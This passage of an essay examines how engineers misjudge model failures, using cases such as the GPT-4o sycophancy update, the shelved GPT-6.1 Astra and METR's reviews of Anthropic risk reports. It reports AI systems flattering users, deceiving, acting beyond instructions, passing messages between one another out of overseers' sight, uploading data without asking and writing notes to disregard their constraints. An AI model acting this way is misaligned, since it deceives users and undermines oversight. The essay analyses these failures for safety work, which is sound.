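On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and on 2 May published a review of its decision to release it, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

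Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the new version despite the testers' concerns, a decision it describes in its review as "the wrong call".

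OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and some researchers there worked on related problems. The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The A/B test was also almost certain to miss this fault, much as the check on costs missed the bias in the health-care program. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering and also raises its score on a test that uses such ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

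OpenAI also wrongly assumed that the changes would work well together. It had tested the new reward, the use of memory and the fresher data separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and the review describes no experiment in which engineers removed the changes one at a time.

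Whether OpenAI should have deferred to its testers depends on how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. The review doesn't report that rate. If testers object to four out of five updates, an objection means little, and a company that obeyed every one would release almost nothing. But the testers' unease did call for a closer look, and spending a few days finding out what bothered them would have been far less trouble than withdrawing the update.

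This case meets all three parts of the standard. OpenAI's review describes the evidence the company trusted, the decision it based on that evidence, and the result. It also records that OpenAI wrongly expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so did not announce it in advance. The review is weaker evidence because OpenAI wrote it afterwards, when hindsight could make a vague complaint seem clearer than it had been. But the company had little to gain from revealing that its own testers had expressed doubts, and its quick withdrawal of the update fits its account.

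### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that looked better by some measures and worse by others. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that this time it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers.

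OpenAI's procedures had changed since the GPT-4o update. In April 2025, OpenAI used tests for deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. In its review, the company promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests looked good. This change could plausibly have led to the 2026 decision, though many other things had changed by then, including how much a model could do on its own if it misbehaved.

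OpenAI also had better evidence than in 2025, when the people with doubts had only a feeling to set against the favourable numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the previous model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users. The company therefore already had tests for both faults before it decided on GPT-6.1 Astra, and the people with doubts had numbers to support them.

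OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group of staff had used internally. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from those failures. An engineer who had seen only the earlier test results would have had no reason to expect the failures.

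When a company shelves a model, nobody can check whether the decision was right. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, users would soon have found out whether the tests exaggerated the danger. Tests can understate the danger too, since a model that passes them may still misbehave in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each of its methods has limits and discusses the problem of models that notice they are being tested.

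The case only partly meets the standard. The test findings and the decision are on record, at least in summary, but there was no harmful outcome. The planned October date is also weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI firmly believed the model would be ready. On the day it confirmed the decision, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If teams write down why they think a model is safe, the first part of the standard will be much easier to apply to future failures.

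### Where did the errors enter, and who could have caught them?

| Case | Where the error entered | Belief on record? | Decision on record? | Outcome on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care program | Target | Inferred from the design | Yes | Yes |
| Epic sepsis model | Test data: how they defined and dated sepsis | Inferred from the reported score | In part | Accuracy yes, harm to patients no |
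| Uber test car | Assumed conditions: an attentive operator, pedestrians at crossings | In part | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Launch criteria | Yes, in OpenAI's review | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Testing stopped the release | In part | Yes | No release |

These categories overlap. Epic's billing codes were a poor target as well as poor test data, and GPT-4o's launch criteria failed partly because user ratings are a poor proxy for what is good for users. Still, where a mistaken belief enters affects who can find the error. When the target is wrong, the model will pass every test that uses the same target, however much data the engineers hold back. Finding the error in the health-care program required records of illness, and finding the one in the sepsis model required a clinical definition of sepsis. The developers could have obtained such data, and so could any hospital with good records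 and a few analysts. For the sepsis model, a single hospital system was enough.

A doctor using either system would have had much more trouble noticing the problem. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they may notice an odd score, but they can't tell from that that Black patients are sicker on average than white patients with the same score, or what share of sepsis cases an alarm misses. The shortcuts that X-ray models learn are hard to notice from inside one hospital for a similar reason.

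Uber already had the information it needed. Its engineers could have tested the system with a simulated or staged pedestrian in the middle of a block. A camera facing the operator recorded where she was looking, and anyone who regularly reviewed that footage could have learned that operators did not always watch the road. Arizona might also have asked for such checks, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

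OpenAI's testers came closest to catching a mistake in time, but they lacked a test that would have turned their unease into a specific claim, and enough authority to delay the launch until someone built one. Users provided the evidence within about two days after the launch, because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. The bias in the health-care program was visible only in statistics about thousands of people, so ordinary use would not have revealed it so quickly.

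The people who built GPT-6.1 Astra also tested it and decided whether to release it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. One reason is the commercial pressure to release, and the health-care cases suggest another, that a company can be sincere and still judge its product by a measure that hides the fault.

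## What makes engineers' beliefs more accurate?

Engineers can improve a model without learning where it fails. Extra training sentences made BERT much better at telling who had called whom but barely changed its score on the usual test, so an engineer who looked only at that score would have missed both the fault and the repair. To find out whether a remedy improves beliefs, researchers have to ask people what a model will do and compare their answers with what it does. Most studies instead count the faults people find or ask them whether a tool helped. People's opinions of a tool are weak evidence, since data scientists have also been satisfied with charts they misread.

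### A list of things to test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, proposed that engineers test language systems one ability at a time, as software testers do. CheckList suggests ten abilities, such as coping with negation, typos, names and the order of events, and three kinds of test for each:

- Simple sentences with a known right answer.
- Changes that should make no difference, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline.
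- Changes that should push the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it seem more positive.

One of the tests, for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", with software filling in different nouns and adjectives. The right answer is positive or neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial programs of 2019 got every sentence wrong, and Google's got 90.4% wrong. A version of BERT got 84.8% wrong, although it got 91.5% right on the ordinary held-out test sentences that contained a negation. Even an engineer who had checked its accuracy on those ordinary sentences would have misjudged how well it handled negation.

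The researchers then invited the team responsible for Microsoft's program to try the method. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and had repeatedly fixed faults that staff or customers had found. In about five hours, it thought of roughly 30 new tests and ran about 20 of them with the researchers' help. It found many faults it hadn't known about. The paper doesn't give the number, and nobody checked what the team would have found in five more hours of its usual testing.

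A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience of language systems, eight of them from industry, spent two hours testing a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A third of them got no help, a third got the list of abilities, and a third also got the software for filling in templates. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | List | List and templates |
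|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that exposed a fault worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for more than 80% of the gain in faults found. Among people who had the list, about 54% of the tests they chose exposed a fault worth fixing, compared with 38% among people without help. This fits the idea that engineers miss failures mainly because some kinds of input never occur to them. Each group had only six people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

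Participants found more faults and rated how much they had learned about the model at 4.7 out of 5. The increase in faults found is good evidence that they learned something. But they never had to predict the model's answers to new questions, so the study didn't measure how accurate their overall understanding of it became.

The method takes only a few hours per model, but it can't reveal problems with abilities that nobody lists. Passing a simple test also proves little. The commercial programs correctly treated "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro's team warned that this did not show they were fair. If customers rarely write one type of sentence, a program that gets every such sentence wrong may still do well in use, and an engineer who takes the 100% failure rate as typical will underestimate it.

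### Software that searches for weak slices

Slice-discovery software starts from a model's errors, so engineers don't have to guess where it will fail. The software runs the model on labelled held-out images and converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It then looks for groups of similar images that the model often gets wrong. A person looks at each group and describes what its images have in common, such as "broccoli on pizza". That description is a belief about where the model fails, and it may be false.

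Johnson and colleagues tested people's beliefs about where a model fails. The model detected everyday objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw 12 groups of images and described where the model seemed to do badly. Some groups came from two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

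Of the 136 descriptions for which they found enough photographs, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant.

A description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown from a group was no more likely to be correct. Such descriptions were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' groups. For example, a model might find 70% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. Given 100 photographs of fenced giraffes, it would miss about 30. Software that searches for errors might then group 15 of those misses with 5 of the successes. An engineer who sees that group would naturally conclude that fences confuse the model, although they make no difference. Checking other photographs of fenced giraffes would correct the mistake.

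People also disagreed about what they saw. The three students who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' groups. If only one engineer examines the output, the team's beliefs will depend partly on which engineer it is.

This study comes closest to measuring the accuracy of engineers' beliefs, because it compared people's beliefs with the model's behaviour. Between a quarter and a half of the beliefs that people formed with these tools were wrong, so an engineer who skips the final check risks acting on a false one. A company might, for example, spend months collecting photographs of snow for a model that already handles snow well. The students looked at 12 groups in less than an hour, but checking each description takes more work. The tools also need labelled data, and no such tool can find a slice that is missing from the data.

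### Writing predictions down and scoring them

Before running any experiment, an engineer can write down the probability of a particular result. The Brier score is a common way to grade such predictions. It is the average of (p − y)² across the predictions, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

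Suppose an engineer predicts whether a new X-ray model will be at least 90% accurate on four slices:

| Slice | Predicted chance | At least 90% accurate? | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from a new hospital | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Children | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Portable scanners | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Older scanners | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The average score is about 0.30, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Most of that score comes from the confident mistake about children. If the engineer had given that slice 60%, the average would have been 0.19.

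Four predictions are far too few to judge anyone, but 20 can be enough. If an engineer makes 20 unrelated predictions with 90% confidence and only 15 come true, that is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. If 90% had been the right figure each time, the chance of 15 or fewer coming true would be about 4%. A team that runs several experiments a week could collect 20 such predictions within a month or two.

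Writing down a prediction takes about a minute, and the record prevents engineers from later believing they had expected the result all along. It is less clear whether scoring predictions makes engineers more accurate, because the studies of expert predictions about AI measured accuracy without testing whether keeping score improved it. Writing numbers down is not enough by itself, since someone also has to compare the predictions with the results and show people the comparison. Developers in METR's first trial recorded both their forecasts and their working times, and still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

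Scoring also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to ask about. A record from one period can mislead in the next if AI progress speeds up or slows down.

### Can software make the prediction?

Betley's team found out only after training that insecure code had made its models hostile in unrelated conversations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could predict such effects by reading the training data beforehand. They gave 17 models extra training on 32 sets of examples, some harmless and some with planted faults. They then used multiple-choice questions to check whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, had clearly increased. The forecaster had to give the probability of each increase without seeing the trained model. The final test used the five most capable models and sets of examples that had played no part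 in building the forecaster.

Leading AI models did badly when the researchers asked them directly for predictions. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of 0.653, where guessing would give 0.5. The team's system reached 0.801. It uses an AI agent to sample the training examples and report what is wrong with them. A second step rates how strongly the examples encourage the misbehaviour in question and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour was in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it.

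The system's Brier score was 0.134, which looks excellent next to 0.25. But misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of the test cases, so someone who always said 22% would have scored

0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172

Compared with that, the system reduced the score by about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four pieces of information, ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the system did (0.785), but it estimated the risk of each case poorly (Brier score 0.206).

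On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, then in 100 typical cases, 22 of them harmful, it would catch about 15 of the harmful ones, miss about 7, and raise about 24 false alarms. An alarm should therefore raise an engineer's estimate of the chance of harm from 22% to about 39%, and the absence of one should lower it to about 11%. This is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but too weak to replace examining them.

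No engineers took part, so nobody has measured whether these forecasts make their beliefs more accurate. An engineer who trusted the forecasts too much could even become worse informed. The team also used its system to remove suspicious examples from training data. This often reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions, but in longer conversations the improvement over unfiltered data was within the margin of error. Even a clear improvement in the model would not have shown that its engineers understood it better.

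The forecaster takes little computation to run because its agent reads only one or two hundred examples, but building it required results from hundreds of training runs. It forecasts only the kinds of misbehaviour that its makers defined, and they tested it only on extra training in which a model imitates 1,000 examples. It may not work for training that uses rewards, which makes up much of the training of current models.

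### Outside review

People who work at the same company often share assumptions, so a company may ask outsiders to check its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic based this argument on its view that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop lesser misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

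In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

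The reason matters because the next model will be more capable. Suppose a company and a reviewer each estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has harmful aims | 1% | 20% |
| It is capable enough to act on them | 50% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Risk from this model | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough | 0.05% | 5% |

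The two agree exactly about the current model and differ a hundredfold about the next one. The figures are invented, and both real arguments are far more detailed. But the example shows why the company could not conclude from a year without a catastrophe that its reasons were sound, since both sets of beliefs predict such a year. To find out who is right, someone has to test the parts separately, such as by planting bad behaviour and checking whether the monitoring catches it. Anthropic's list of limitations included the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

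Outside reviewers can be wrong too. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may have learned in training to do well on the available tests. If so, outsiders who rely on those tests can make the same mistake as insiders.

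Better access helps with only part of this. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced in mid-October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. METR was free to state its main conclusions in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. As a result, engineers elsewhere can't check much of the reasoning behind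 those conclusions.

Nobody has measured whether such reviews make a company's staff more accurate. In May, METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. METR also reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic revised between February and March, but the revision doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

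The clearest gain came before METR had examined anything, when Anthropic was assembling records for METR and found a fourth intrusion by its models that its first search had missed. This is a single case, but it suggests that having to show records to an outsider can make people look in places they had ruled out. Outside review takes months of skilled work on both sides and risks exposing trade secrets.

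### Reporting behaviour before anyone can explain it

Engineers who see a model do something odd may keep quiet until they understand it, while engineers at other companies go on believing that models don't do such things. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a policy meant to shorten that delay, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It lets any employee flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Larger investigations take longer. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's importance is uncertain, and it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. Staff who think a case should be public but are overruled can go to senior leadership.

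Publishing the behaviour first is faster, and a plain description of what a model did stays useful even if the first explanation turns out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, had to qualify its early account of why its models had attacked real systems.

OpenAI published six cases along with the policy. In one, models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to ask each other for help and share answers. An engineer who assumed the exercises were isolated would have misread the results, because a model could have got its answer from another one. In another case, a model uploaded data to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user. OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months, so the October upload may have gone unnoticed for quite a while, a delay that a reporting rule can't shorten.

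There is some evidence that disclosure changes beliefs at other companies, since OpenAI's news of an escape led Anthropic to check its own tests. That disclosure came before the new policy, which is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Researchers could measure it by asking engineers at other companies to predict how often their own models do what the reports describe, showing the reports to half of the engineers, and then running the tests.

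The policy takes staff time and causes some embarrassment. Publishing details too early could also help attackers, so OpenAI allows delays for security and legal reasons. The policy is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI can still conceal cases. Forlini also notes that outsiders were the first to report an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki page as a message board.

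Even a complete description of an incident may not help an engineer predict how often it will happen. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had written notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent. The rate would be 1% if the model wrote 2,700 notes in all, but one in a million if it wrote 27 million. An engineer at another company also needs the total number of notes to judge whether to expect the same from their own model.
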